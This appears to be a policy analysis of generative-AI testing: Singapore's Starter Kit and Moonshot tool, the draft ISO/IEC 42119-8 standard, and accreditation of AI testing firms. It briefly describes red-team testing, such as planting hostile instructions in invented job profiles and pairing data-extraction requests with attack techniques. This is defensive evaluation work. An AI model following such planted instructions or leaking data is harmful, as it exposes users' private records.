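The exceptions are "hard gates" for severe or irreversible harm. The threshold is zero failures on benchmark tests for illegal content, such as child sexual exploitation material, or for high-stakes topics, such as self-harm. Passing means the developer has dealt with the known cases in the benchmark, and IMDA accepts that the application may still fail on others. If a regulation sets a threshold, that threshold applies.

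For everything else, IMDA suggests checking that an application does at least as well as the staff who did the job before, the underlying model, its own previous version or competing products. Comparing it with competing products is difficult because companies rarely publish test results for their applications, and existing leaderboards mostly rank models.

The kit describes one default pass mark, used by Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies. Litmus has 1,600 prompts and requires safe responses to 95 percent of them unless the agency chooses another figure, so an application could give 80 unsafe responses and pass. The reasoning is that most users are benign and no application can resist every attack. However, a single failure that could mislead citizens or give them harmful specialised advice requires investigation. IMDA presents Litmus as a case study, but companies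 looking for a number may well copy the 95 percent threshold.

IMDA has a sound reason for leaving thresholds open, but the policy also lets a careless deployer choose an easy one. Two applications that have both "passed" may therefore differ greatly in quality.

### Project Moonshot and the power of defaults

The AI Verify Foundation's testing tool is older than the kit. IMDA released the tool as an open beta on May 31, 2024, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches generative AI testing toolkit Project Moonshot* (2024). Organisations only had to connect their applications and choose from pre-set criteria, as Singapore Law Watch's *S'pore rolls out new toolkit to test gen AI safety* explains.

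Moonshot groups its tests into "cookbooks", and the foundation made one for each of the draft's four risks. A user selects an application, enters an access key and picks a cookbook. The tool then sends the prompts, scores the answers and produces a grade. AI Verify Foundation's *moonshot cicd* describes a version that fits into a company's software release process, so tests for the same four risks can run automatically when developers change the product.

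A default test set like this could become a norm faster than the kit's text, which runs to more than 100 pages. Following the text properly means writing questions, finding experts and choosing metrics. Running a cookbook takes little more than an access key, so a busy company will probably start there and may go no further. The defaults also fix details that the text leaves open. In most of the undesirable content tests, Meta's Llama Guard 2 classifies answers as safe or unsafe, so its mistakes become part of the criterion. The foundation chose it because it missed fewer unsafe answers than the alternatives, and users can replace it. Companies that keep the defaults use the same questions and the same classifier, so their scores are comparable and buyers can ask for results on those specific tests.

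The defaults are a poor match for the advice in version 1.0. The hallucination cookbook that the AI Verify Foundation describes contains 17,487 multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and 276 multiple-choice or true-or-false questions about Singapore, but IMDA warns in the kit that testing a conversational chatbot with only multiple-choice questions would not give meaningful results. The data disclosure cookbook has 100 privacy prompts from MLCommons, which, according to a footnote in the kit, do not directly test for leakage. The adversarial cookbook uses 251 prompts from Meta's CyberSecEval. IMDA considers the next edition of that benchmark unsuitable for testing a whole application unless it is changed, because it works by altering the system prompt.

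The undesirable content cookbook fits better, with 900 MLCommons prompts and 59 questions about sensitive situations in Singapore. The Starter Kit has no cookbook for bias, which IMDA considers too dependent on context for a public benchmark.

The foundation's guide to the cookbooks is undated but probably older than version 1.0, since it lists a CyberSecEval upgrade as upcoming and version 1.0 describes it as available. IMDA is also developing its own benchmarks for Singapore and Southeast Asia, covering local facts, Singapore law and locally offensive content. But version 1.0 still directs readers to this guide. A company that ran all four cookbooks could truthfully advertise that it had run the Starter Kit's tests while ignoring most of the kit's recommendations.

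### A clinic's chatbot from start to finish

Suppose a clinic builds a chatbot that books appointments and answers patients' questions from the clinic's leaflets. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

The clinic first lists what the chatbot will do and which of the five risks apply. IMDA's own medical example is an internal tool, for which it rates leakage and adversarial prompts as lesser concerns. The clinic rates both as high because its chatbot talks to the public and can look up appointments. Inaccuracy matters because a patient might fast for too few hours before a procedure after getting a wrong answer. Bias matters because the chatbot might give some groups less urgent advice for the same symptoms. Undesirable content matters because some patients will mention self-harm.

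The clinic then sets its thresholds. It finds that its staff answer 94 percent of a sample of patients' questions correctly, and it requires 95 percent from the chatbot. It adopts the kit's threshold of zero harmful replies about self-harm and adds its own rule that the chatbot must never reveal another patient's details. Advice on urgency may change in no more than 3 percent of cases when only the patient's sex, age or language changes.

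IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a broad one. The clinic's nurses write 150 medical questions with correct answers, and 50 messages about self-harm, some direct and some veiled. The developers create 40 requests for the records of invented patients and combine each with five attack techniques to make 200 attacks. They also prepare 100 pairs of symptom descriptions that differ in one personal detail, and 40 ordinary requests that the chatbot should fulfil.

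An LLM judge scores the medical answers. The nurses check 50 of its decisions and disagree with four, so the developers rewrite the judge's instructions and score the answers again. The kit recommends this kind of check but does not specify how many decisions to examine or how much disagreement is acceptable.

The chatbot answers 144 of the 150 questions correctly, or 96 percent, which is above the threshold. But in one of its six errors, it tells the parent of a feverish newborn to wait until the next day. IMDA warns that a high score can hide dangerous failures, and the clinic decides not to launch. Component testing shows that the search step had fetched a leaflet about older children. The chatbot also reveals an invented patient's details in three of the 200 attacks.

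The developers label the leaflets by age group, restrict the chatbot to the logged-in patient's records, and repeat all the tests. This time the chatbot gets 147 questions right, or 98 percent, and the nurses consider the three remaining errors harmless. It leaks nothing in 200 attacks and gives no harmful reply to the 50 messages about self-harm. Its advice changes in two of the 100 pairs. It wrongly refuses three of the 40 ordinary requests, and the clinic decides to tolerate this. The clinic reports these results with the thresholds, the sizes of the test sets and the version of the chatbot.

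| Step | What the kit settles | What the clinic has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing risks | Five risks to consider, and factors that make them more serious | Which risks matter, and how much |
| Setting thresholds | Zero failures for illegal content and self-harm | Every other figure |
| Building test data | Rough sizes and the kinds of prompt to include | The questions and the correct answers |
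| Scoring | Definitions of the metrics, and the need for human checks | The choice of judge, and how accurate it must be |
| Interpreting results | Review of individual failures, and repeat tests after changes | Which errors are tolerable |
| Reporting | Documentation of any change to a threshold | The format, and who sees the report |

A second clinic could follow the same steps with easier questions and report the same 98 percent, so anyone comparing the two would have to see the questions. Martin Saerbeck of the testing firm AIQURIS, quoted by the AI Verify Foundation, called running tests and computing numbers "the easy part" and said that choosing the tests and interpreting the results was hard. The kit helps a good deal with choosing tests but less with deciding whether the results are good enough.

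None of these tests checks whether an appointment appears in the calendar. Version 1.0 covers applications that generate text. IMDA leaves agents for later guidance and leaves other functions to ordinary software testing. Chee described a separate kit for agents, which covers the tools they use. Computer Weekly had earlier reported that IMDA was basing its guidelines for testing agents on the first kit.

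### Which lessons came from the pilot

Seven of the 13 case studies in version 1.0 come from the pilot. The advice to build test data for the particular application has the most support, as it did in the pilot. CheckMate's custom prompts are one example. In another, AIDX tested the public health chatbot of Synapxe, Singapore's health technology agency, with about 500 benchmark cases and 700 adversarial prompts. Synthetic prompts alone were not enough there, and the case also supports IMDA's advice to involve specialists in setting thresholds.

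A specific case also supports the recommendation to test in every language that users speak. Vulcan, the tester, reported that the guardrails on a manufacturer's internal chatbot worked in English but failed in Chinese. IMDA repeats the pilot's call for human calibration of LLM judges, but the pilot produced no error rates on which to base a stricter rule.

The pilot had already included a case of testing for bias, the new fifth risk. MIND Interview's tester assigned identical answers to invented job candidates of different races and genders and compared their scores using the American four-fifths rule, under which a group's selection rate deserves investigation if it is below 80 percent of the reference group's. If an employer hires 50 of 100 applicants from one group and 30 of 100 from another, the ratio is 30/50, or 60 percent. IMDA had this case when it wrote the draft, so it probably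 added bias more because its priorities had changed, perhaps prompted by the consultation, than because it had new evidence.

Much of the rest of the Starter Kit came from other sources. The ten fairness measures come from the AI Verify toolkit, and the criteria for a good test dataset draw on work by Stanford researchers and the AI company Anthropic. Litmus and KnowOrNot came from Singapore's Government Technology Agency. KnowOrNot removes facts from an application's knowledge base one at a time and checks whether the model still tries to answer. The pilot's organisers never asked for test results, so the pilot could hardly have supplied thresholds.

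The kit also repeats at least one mistake from the pilot's report. A footnote puts the number of prompts needed to detect a 0.01 percent failure rate at roughly 10,000, but the correct number is about nine times that.

The pilot participants' main request was for consistent results between testers, which the kit does not yet provide. Yifan Jia of AIDX wanted standards that would make results from different tools and vendors comparable. IMDA lists comparability as future work. As long as testers choose their own questions, judges and thresholds, two testers can both follow the kit and reach different verdicts.

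### Who uses it

The clearest evidence that the kit is being used comes from programmes that IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation run themselves. The Sandbox directs new participants to the kit, and the foundation's accreditation scheme uses it to assess testers. The foundation has also published a Sandbox test of a job-matching system, and the test uses several of the kit's risk names and methods. The testers put hostile instructions into invented candidates' profiles, and looked for bias by copying profiles and changing the race, gender or language. These methods were common before the kit existed, so the overlap does not prove that the testers followed it.

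There is little evidence from outside these programmes. More than 60 companies commented on the draft, which shows interest but not that they use the kit. *Beyond the Checklist*, a blog post by the software firm Spritle, praises the kit for naming risks in plain language that legal and compliance staff can understand, but a vendor's favourable post is weak evidence that companies are changing how they test.

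## ISO/IEC 42119-8: a proposed international standard for testing generative AI

Singapore is trying to get the ideas in its Starter Kit included in a proposed international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8. The standard would cover the assessment of generative AI systems that take a text prompt and return text, such as chatbots and summarisers. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two federations of national standards bodies, would publish it jointly.

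The case for the proposed standard resembles what participants in Singapore's pilot asked for. *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, the proposal that Britain's national standards body, BSI, put online for comment, says a standard would make assessments reproducible and their results easier to compare. It also says that industry, including model developers, increasingly wants one.

### Who votes and how long it takes

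ISO and IEC handle AI through a joint subcommittee called ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. Each country has one vote, cast by its national standards body. Countries that take an active part are called P-members (for "participating"), and the others observe. Companies have no vote, but a national body can nominate their staff as experts, and the experts write the drafts. Some international organisations take part as "liaisons". They can't vote, but the committee has to treat their comments like those of a country.

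ISO/IEC (2026), in their joint *Directives*, set out the route to a full International Standard:

| Stage | What happens | Time allowed | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Countries vote on whether to start | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens it | Two-thirds of the P-members voting; in a large committee, at least five of those in favour must also supply experts |
| Preparatory | Experts write a working draft | No fixed length | The experts, by consensus |
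| Committee | Countries comment on the draft | 8 to 16 weeks a round | The P-members, by consensus, as judged by the chair |
| Enquiry | All national bodies can vote | 12 weeks | Two-thirds of the P-members voting, with no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | Countries vote on the final text, if it has changed since the enquiry | 8 weeks for the two most advanced documents in this series | National bodies, in a last ballot |

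Consensus here means general agreement without sustained opposition from an important part of the interests concerned, so no single country has a veto. The second test at the enquiry stage protects countries that did not help with the draft. Suppose P-members vote 22 to 8 in favour, and other countries vote 15 to 5 in favour. The draft has the support of 73 percent of the P-members, but it fails because 13 of the 50 votes, or 26 percent, are negative.

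A project that has not reached the approval stage after 36 months lapses automatically. International Standards can get one extension of up to a year.

ISO and IEC also publish *technical specifications*, which can take a shorter route. If the market needs one quickly, a committee may publish the experts' final working draft as a technical specification. According to ISO, national bodies circulate an enquiry draft as widely as they can in their own countries and base their votes on the comments. A document that skips the enquiry misses this consultation, so it may receive less scrutiny.

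### Singapore's announcement and ISO's entry

The vote on whether to start work on 42119-8 closed on June 10, 2025, according to *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, an entry in the catalogue of Serbia's standards institute (ISS). The proposal evidently passed, because *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8*, an entry from the German standards body DIN, gives September 12, 2025 as the start of the project. The drafting went to a working group that SC 42 shares with the subcommittee for software engineering.

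On April 20, 2026, Singapore announced that it had "put forward a new international standard". In the press release, Enterprise Singapore and IMDA called it the first of its kind for testing generative AI. SC 42 opened its 17th plenary meeting in Singapore that day, with the draft on the agenda. More than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts were expected to attend.

In June 2026, however, ISO's own catalogue listed 42119-8 as an "approved work item", meaning that the committee had agreed to do the work. ISO put the project at stage 20.00, which *Stage codes* defines as a new project registered in the work programme, and noted that a working group had prepared a draft. In July, DIN still listed it as an approved work item. The draft had therefore not formally reached the committee stage more than a year after the vote.

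The catalogue entry also lists the document as a technical specification. ISO uses this type for work still under technical development, or when members cannot immediately agree on an International Standard. It publishes these specifications for immediate use and to collect feedback, and may later turn them into International Standards.

The press release uses the word "proposed" in its subheading and links to ISO's entry. But a reader who saw only the opening sentence would probably have thought the standard was much closer to completion than it was.

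### What a buyer can rely on

ISO/IEC 42119-8 is still a working draft, and the experts can rewrite it at any time. If a hospital buying a chatbot required tests "in accordance with ISO/IEC 42119-8", the clause would have no fixed content, and the hospital could not buy a copy of the draft to check what the supplier had promised. Customers of a testing firm that advertises "alignment" with the draft can't verify that claim either. For now, the hospital would do better to name the tests it wants, perhaps from the Starter Kit, and ask to see the questions.

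Publication would solve most of this problem, since a contract can cite a technical specification as easily as a full standard. Regulators might be more cautious, because World Trade Organization rules give International Standards a special status, and a technical specification that ISO issues partly to gather feedback may not have that status. The specification would not automatically count as a European harmonised standard either.

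Even after publication, 42119-8 would not cover a voicebot, an image generator or the actions of an agent, because it covers only text input and text output. If the hospital's chatbot also booked appointments, the specification could help a tester assess its answers but not its bookings. Singapore's programme has already moved beyond this scope with the kit for testing agents that Chee described.

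Another document in the same series took 32 months from registration to its first final vote. At that pace, the final vote on 42119-8 would open in about May 2028, four months before the 36-month limit. This estimate is uncertain because it rests on one document, and a text that builds on existing guidelines might move faster.

### The rest of the series

The number 42119 belongs to a series on testing AI, and 42119-8 is part 8.

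Part 2 is an overview, and the only one of the four parts discussed here that had clearly been published by mid-2026. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC TS 42119-2* (2025) dates the publication to early November 2025. Part 2 is also a technical specification, 34 pages long and priced at 159 Swiss francs (ISO, 2025). It adapts an older series of software testing standards, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, to AI. A team first identifies the risks of its system and then chooses tests to match. The table of contents in iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC DTS 42119-2* (2025), the final draft, lists tests for data quality and for AI models, and measures of how much of a system the tests have covered. An annex gives a worked example of a risk assessment.

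In *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026), the testing company SGS, which has a commercial interest in such work, welcomed part 2 as "a significant step forward". Singapore, however, argues in its proposal that because part 2 applies to every type of AI system, it is too general for someone who has to test a chatbot.

Part 3 covers *verification*, which checks a system against its specification, and *validation*, which checks whether it meets its users' needs. It describes three ways of analysing a system: mathematical proof, simulation and statistical evaluation. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC DTS 42119-3* (2025) reproduces much of the draft, including a method for proving that a neural network has a desired property. Suppose the property is that an image classifier which recognises a photograph of a dog will also recognise slightly darker or lighter versions of it. The tester writes the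 condition on the input as a formula α, the network itself as φ, and the correct result as β. A program called a solver then searches for a case in which

α ∧ φ ∧ ¬β

is true, meaning that the input is allowed, the network behaves as built, and the result is wrong. If the solver finds one, the tester has a counterexample. If it can show that no such case exists, the property holds for every allowed input, which no amount of sampling could establish.

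According to the draft, this kind of proof is computationally hard for deep neural networks and becomes harder as they grow. Large language models are among the biggest networks in use, and "a helpful and harmless answer" is also difficult to write as a formula. Part 8 therefore focuses on sending prompts to a system and judging the replies.

Part 3 has also had trouble in committee, and it shows that a document can be delayed for many months even after a final draft is written. Genorma's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 17847* lists the project under an earlier number, registered in November 2022. Countries voted on a final draft between July 18 and September 12, 2025, and on October 30 ISO's records showed it as referred back to the committee. A second final draft was ready for formal approval on February 6, 2026, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC DTS 42119-3.2*. In August, ANSI's *ISO/IEC FDIS DTS 42119-3.2*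 (2026), a listing in the US standards body's shop, still showed that draft as the most recent version.

Part 7 is about red teaming for all types of AI systems. According to ISS's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, it will cover how to identify risks and routes of attack, plan and carry out the exercise, and report the findings. The committee registered the project on April 15, 2025, and DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7* still listed it as an approved work item in late August 2026.

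ISO's summary describes part 8 as building on "existing standards" and gives two examples: part 7, and ISO/IEC 23282, on evaluating systems that process human language. Part 7 was still a draft, and the proposal itself labelled ISO/IEC 23282 an approved work item. Part 8 therefore relies on texts that may still change. A delay to either could delay part 8, or mean that part 8 has to include new material in place of what it was meant to borrow.

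### What part 8 would settle

The proposal treats benchmarking and red teaming as complementary, because benchmark testers fix their criteria in advance while red teamers improvise. The specification would describe the strengths and limits of both methods and explain how to analyse, interpret and document the results.

Part 8 would limit red teaming to attacks made through prompts. The proposal excludes data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data, and model inversion, in which an attacker uses the model's outputs to infer its training data. The stated reason is that governments and industry mostly use prompts when they red-team for safety. A system could therefore do well in a part 8 assessment and still have serious security weaknesses.

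It is less clear how much part 8 will contain about benchmarks. Singapore's press release describes a focus on benchmarking and red teaming. ISO's summary mentions only red teaming by name. The proposal plans to take much of the material on benchmarking from other documents, including ISO/IEC 42106, which ISO/IEC (2026) have since published as a technical report. But MLCommons, which is helping with part 8, presents it under the heading "Defining Good Benchmarks" and expects guidance on how to construct them. The emphasis may have shifted during drafting, or each organisation may be describing the part that interests it most. Outsiders cannot settle the question from a draft that they cannot read. (NIST, by contrast, has experimented with publishing "zero drafts" before the formal process begins.)

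Under the proposal, part 8 will provide a "qualitative, objective-driven specification" of what an assessment should cover and how to approach it, and will not prescribe quantities such as a minimum number of prompts. IMDA made a similar choice in the Starter Kit.

This is hard to reconcile with the promise of comparable results. If a chatbot gives an unsafe answer to 2 percent of prompts, a tester who sends 50 prompts has a 36 percent chance of seeing none, while a tester who sends 1,000 can expect about 20.

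Leaving the numbers out is defensible, because the right sample size, like the Starter Kit's thresholds, depends on the use, and a number would be hard to correct once countries had voted on it. The standard could provide much of the benefit of a fixed number by requiring every report to state how many prompts the tester sent, where they came from and how uncertain the result is. Readers of the first tester's report would then at least know that "no failures" meant none in 50 attempts. The proposal's plans for documentation would allow such a rule but do not require it.

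### Benchmark makers in the working group

Besides its tests of computing speed, the MLCommons consortium produces a safety benchmark, AILuminate. In a post written the month after SC 42 met in Sydney, it reported that parts 2 and 3 both cite its benchmarks as examples of standardised testing. (The post also described both parts as having reached the publication stage, which was correct only for part 2.)

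MLCommons argues that standards should refer to open, community-developed benchmarks instead of proprietary methods. A start-up or university laboratory could then run the same tests as a large technology company without paying licence fees. People in different countries could also cite the same test when they describe what a system can do. These advantages are greatest for small firms and are directly relevant to the lack of comparability criticised in the proposal.

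The worry is that companies may influence how their own products are measured. MLCommons vice president Vijay Janapa Reddi described its work as "bringing together all the hardware and software players" in VentureBeat's *MLCommons releases new benchmarks to boost ML performance*. Many of those players sell products that MLCommons tests. MLCommons is frank about the value of taking part in ISO's work, quoting the truism that "standards are made by those in the room". It also invites its members to contribute through its working groups, so that they can avoid the formal ISO process. A company could therefore have one employee in a national delegation and another advising MLCommons.

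ISO's rules provide some protection. A liaison organisation must be non-profit and have a process for reaching consensus among its members, and it has no vote. But voting probably gives less influence than drafting, because a working group settles the definitions and examples long before most national bodies read the text. Few of those bodies are likely to have much experience of building AI benchmarks.

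The stakes are low for parts 2 and 3. Part 3 covers benchmarking in an annex marked "informative", meaning it contains no requirements. The list of abbreviations there also includes HELM, Stanford University's framework for evaluating language models, so MLCommons does not seem to be the only source of examples. But an example in an official document can still become a default, as MLCommons' prompts already have in the Starter Kit's software.

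Part 8 is a more serious case because, if it does define what makes a good benchmark, MLCommons will have helped to write the criteria by which buyers judge its own products and those of its competitors. Excluding MLCommons would be a mistake, since most of the people who know how benchmarks go wrong have built them. It would be better for part 8 to set criteria that any benchmark could meet, and to require benchmark makers to disclose who funded the test and who had access to the questions beforehand. Governments should make the same disclosures, because the proposal also names two state-backed testing tools, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's own Moonshot, as examples.

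## Accrediting the testers: Singapore's scheme and the British alternative

Singapore's Starter Kit leaves many choices to the tester, and ISO/IEC 42119-8 will probably do the same, so a buyer still has to trust whoever runs the test.

*Accreditation* is formal recognition by an authoritative body that a tester is competent within a stated scope. Singapore accredited its first AI testing firms in October 2026. The British government had considered accrediting firms a year earlier, but judged the market too immature and chose to work towards a profession of qualified individuals instead.

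### Singapore's AI Tester Accreditation Programme

Josephine Teo, Singapore's Minister for Digital Development and Information, announced the scheme on May 18, 2026. The AI Verify Foundation, which runs it, complained that businesses struggled to find capable AI testing firms because there was no clear definition of a qualified one (EDB, 2026). The foundation promised to assess firms against a "meaningful and practical bar" (Roy Choudhury, 2026).

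The scheme is open to companies that sell technical testing of generative AI applications as a service, but not to those that sell only testing software. The criteria in AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, which predates the launch, are one technical check and four checks on the company.

For the technical check, assessors compare the specific services a firm claims to offer with guidelines such as the Starter Kit. If a firm says it tests chatbots for data leakage, an assessor might ask whether it plants marker phrases in the chatbot's documents, as IMDA recommends, and whether it can produce evidence from earlier tests. The published criteria contain no pass mark and do not mention watching a firm at work.

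The company checks require a firm to be in good standing, with a relevant track record, enough money to stay in business and enough capacity to do the work. The services it declares must match what it can do. It must also commit to business activity in Singapore, a requirement that does not measure competence. Advai, the British firm that tested CheckMate's fact-checker in the pilot, would have to make that commitment to qualify.

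The foundation charges no fees. Accreditation lasts 12 months, after which a firm has to apply again and meet any new criteria.

The foundation had planned to open the scheme in the third quarter of 2026, but it launched on October 14, when IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, named the first five firms. The list below gives the firms and the applications they had recently tested, mostly taken from AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026).

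| Accredited firm | Recent tests in Singapore's programmes |
|---|---|
| AIDX Tech | A job-matching system, an emotional support chatbot for young people, a platform for detecting misinformation |
| Knovel Engineering | An accounting application with agents, a voicebot for medical students, a property company's internal chatbot |
| PwC Singapore | None in the 2026 group; UOB's internal chatbot in the 2025 pilot |
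| Resaro | A question-and-answer tool for legal research |
| Vulcan | An internal chatbot in Thai and English, a retailer's customer service chatbot |

These tests indicate each firm's experience, but not which services its accreditation covers, and neither AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) nor Chee reports this. Buyers need this information because, as Ng stressed, accreditation recognises specific competencies and does not mean that a firm can test every type of AI system. A bank that knows only that Vulcan is accredited can't tell whether Vulcan has shown that it can test a loan adviser for bias.

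### What accreditation does not cover

The foundation warns buyers about several gaps that could easily affect a hospital with a chatbot. *Emergent risks* are outside the scope, so a clean report doesn't cover attack techniques invented after the test. Later changes to the product are also excluded, so if the hospital replaces the underlying language model, the report describes only the old version.

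Problems can also arise when the hospital connects the chatbot to another company's appointment system or uses it in a department the tester did not have in mind. Some *residual risk* remains after any test, and the hospital has to decide whether to accept it and whether to add its own safeguards.

The tester may change as well. If a firm's two best red teamers leave in the second month, its accreditation remains valid for another ten months.

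### The British roadmap

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) set out its plan in the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published on September 3, 2025. DSIT counted more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, which was worth about £1.01 billion in 2024, though independent third-party firms made up a fairly small part of it. DSIT could not tell how good their services were. It cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38 percent of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

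The department weighed three ways to improve quality:

| Option | Who or what gets approval | Expected benefit | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionalisation | Individuals, through certification or a professional register | Firms can show that their staff are qualified | Training courses and qualifications have to exist first |
| Process certification | A method, such as a bias audit | More consistent services from one firm to the next | Slow and expensive, and the methods are still changing |
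| Accreditation | The firm | A mark of credibility that may also help it sell abroad | Few standards to assess firms against |

DSIT chose professionalisation for the near term. It worried that certifying a process would imply a consensus that did not exist, and would make it harder for firms to update their methods. It was also concerned about the cost of certification. Approval under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, takes six months to a year on average, and many firms stay out because of the price. DSIT thought it would be difficult to write one set of requirements for accrediting assurance firms, because their services differ so much.

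These are good reasons for caution, but the lack of agreed methods is a problem for professionalisation too, because what a competent AI tester should know depends partly on which tests work. DSIT accepted that setting up a regulated professional body might be premature. Still, knowledge of statistics, law and experimental design goes out of date more slowly than a set of attack prompts, so a qualification could outlast several generations of tests. This is probably the best argument for the British choice, although DSIT did not put it that way.

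DSIT planned a consortium that would spend its first year on a voluntary code of ethics for the new profession, a skills framework, and a map of the information testers need from clients. A certification or registration scheme would come later, perhaps starting with AI auditors. Research by the Alan Turing Institute for DSIT had found no clear route into AI auditing, and assurance firms were training auditors themselves.

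DSIT also committed £11 million to an AI Assurance Innovation Fund. The fund pays for research into new ways to find and address the risks of highly capable AI, not for accrediting testers. It is much larger than DSIT's earlier Fairness Innovation Challenge, which awarded just over £500,000 for work on auditing AI systems for bias.

### Progress since September 2025

The consortium started work about nine months after the roadmap was published. BCS, the professional body for British IT workers, chairs it, and techUK, a trade association for technology companies, leads its industry advisory group, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). If the consortium keeps to its schedule, it should finish the code, the framework and the map around mid-2027.

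*One year on* (techUK, 2026) records that all three were under way by late September 2026. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, was also leading a new Centre for AI Measurement to help deliver the fund's aims. The fund seems to have fallen behind schedule. DSIT had said the first round would open in spring 2026, but techUK was still inviting people to discuss what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications".

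The government's website now labels the roadmap as a publication of the former Starmer government, so its later stages depend on ministers who did not write it.

Britain has not ruled out accreditation altogether. Its national accreditation service, UKAS, has been developing accreditation for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. BSI now has this accreditation from both UKAS and its Dutch counterpart. Singapore launched an equivalent on February 17, 2025, according to the Singapore Accreditation Council's *Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme* (2025). But these certifiers check only a company's processes, so a well-run company could earn a certificate even if its chatbot gives wrong answers. The AI Verify Foundation's scheme is unusual because it accredits firms for technical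 testing.

### Whether Singapore moved too early

A private scheme suggests that accreditation can work if its scope is narrow enough. In August 2026 CREST, a non-profit membership body for the cybersecurity industry, began accrediting firms that test the security of generative AI (Tarre, 2026, *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*). CREST assesses each firm's expertise, methods, tools, quality controls and standards of evidence. The tests must cover the whole system, including the databases and tools that the model uses, according to Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers*.

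CREST could build on its existing accreditation for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a computer system), which applicants must already hold or apply for at the same time. DSIT had no such starting point. There is no equally established accreditation for people who check whether a chatbot summarises medical reports correctly. Singapore's scheme is broader than CREST's because it also covers risks such as inaccuracy and bias, but it is much narrower than the whole British assurance market, so DSIT's objection that the services are too varied has less force in Singapore. DSIT's point about missing standards still applies, since the Singaporean assessors rely on a voluntary guideline from the foundation's own parent, IMDA.

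The main argument for accreditation is that it helps buyers choose. A hospital with no AI specialists can start from a list of five firms instead of judging every sales pitch itself, and the foundation offers to make introductions. The list would be far more useful if each firm's scope of accreditation were public. Even then, the hospital might struggle to compare two accredited firms' reports, because the published criteria don't require a common scale. AIDX has a database of about 10,000 test cases and scores each result from 1 to 5, according to 정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ② AI도 출시 전 '안전검사'…AIDX가 키우는 싱가포르 제3자 검증 생태계*. Vulcan advertises its rate of successful attacks, according to HKTDC's *Vulcan*.

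Supporters also expect accreditation to raise the minimum quality of testing, but there is no evidence of this yet. All five firms had worked in Singapore's pilot or Sandbox, and four of them had handled nine of the 13 tests in the 2026 group, so the foundation mostly gave formal status to testers it already knew. Neither AsiaOne nor Chee says how many firms applied or whether any failed.

The foundation could measure competence directly by building a chatbot with 20 hidden faults and asking every applicant to test it. If a firm reported 24 faults and 18 of them were real, it would have found 90 percent of the planted faults, and 75 percent of its reports would be correct. The results would show whether accredited firms are better than others. They would also show how much two competent testers disagree, which the pilot did not measure.

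DSIT reasonably fears that approval would lock in immature methods, and Singapore's answer is annual renewal. The foundation can add new criteria each year, and IMDA can revise its guidelines without waiting for dozens of countries to vote. A year is still a long time in this field. The foundation describes its scheme as covering generative AI applications, and IMDA published a separate kit for testing agents on the day the first five firms received accreditation. The Starter Kit's flexibility also reduces the danger because it has few fixed requirements that could become outdated, but having so few makes it a weaker basis for judging firms.

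Accreditation may also favour established firms. Waiving the fees helps small companies, but a new firm can't easily show a track record, and may find it even harder to build one once the foundation steers customers towards accredited firms. According to AsiaOne, Ng responded by encouraging more firms with experience to apply, which does little for newcomers. A British qualification would suit start-ups better, because two certified testers could leave a large firm to start their own and keep their credentials.

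But the British plan has its own incumbents. BCS had called for a register of AI assurance professionals before the roadmap appeared, and it welcomed the plan in *Government launches roadmap to trusted third party AI assurance* as reflecting its members' long-standing recommendations. BCS already offers a certificate in the ethical building of AI. As chair of the consortium, it is now helping to design a system in which it could sell qualifications.

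Finally, customers may mistake accreditation for a safety certificate. The AI Verify Foundation says it does not guarantee that any AI system is completely safe, but it also promises that end users will have greater confidence in systems tested by accredited firms. A patient who reads "tested by an accredited firm" on a hospital's website is unlikely to look up the exclusions or learn whether the hospital's chatbot did well in the test. The foundation could limit the confusion by requiring companies that advertise an accredited test to link to a summary of its scope, date and results. DSIT left the certification of AI products out of its plan, and customers are less likely to mistake a person's qualification for a verdict on a product. But a company could still advertise that a certified auditor had examined its chatbot.

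### Who pays the tester

In Singapore's Sandbox, the company that deploys an application agrees commercial terms with the tester. British assurance firms also work for paying clients. Both arrangements give testers a reason to please their clients, who can hire another firm next time. Because most results stay private, outsiders would seldom find out if a tester had been too lenient. The Sandbox's planned contribution to testing fees would not remove this pressure if the deployer still chose the tester.

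The foundation's decision not to charge for accreditation removes one conflict of interest, since it earns nothing by approving a weak applicant. But it also wants to build up the testing industry it is supposed to police, and has promised to create a "pipeline" of firms. It has close ties to some testing firms, since Resaro is a premier member of the foundation and Vulcan is also a member. This does not show that either firm was favoured, but having an outside panel make accreditation decisions would make it easier to believe that neither was.

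Other conflicts come from what testers sell besides testing. PwC's *We know how your business works* advertises help with adopting AI, including a 13-week "kickstarter" programme that ran until March 2026. A firm that had advised a bank on introducing a chatbot would have an interest in finding that the chatbot worked. There is no sign that this happened in PwC's test for UOB. BSI has warned that many groups selling AI audits also develop AI, according to the news aggregator CryptoRank.

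The criteria that the AI Verify Foundation published before the launch include no rule on conflicts of interest. The closest is the check on business scope, which covers only whether a firm can do what it says it can do. By contrast, the UK government defines accreditation as confirming that an organisation can work "competently, impartially, and consistently". Some testers expect the Singaporean scheme to provide the same assurance. Fion Lee-Madan of Asenion, a testing firm that had shown interest in the scheme, told an audience in May that with accreditation "we can prove that we are competent, there is independence", but accreditation under the published criteria would prove only competence.

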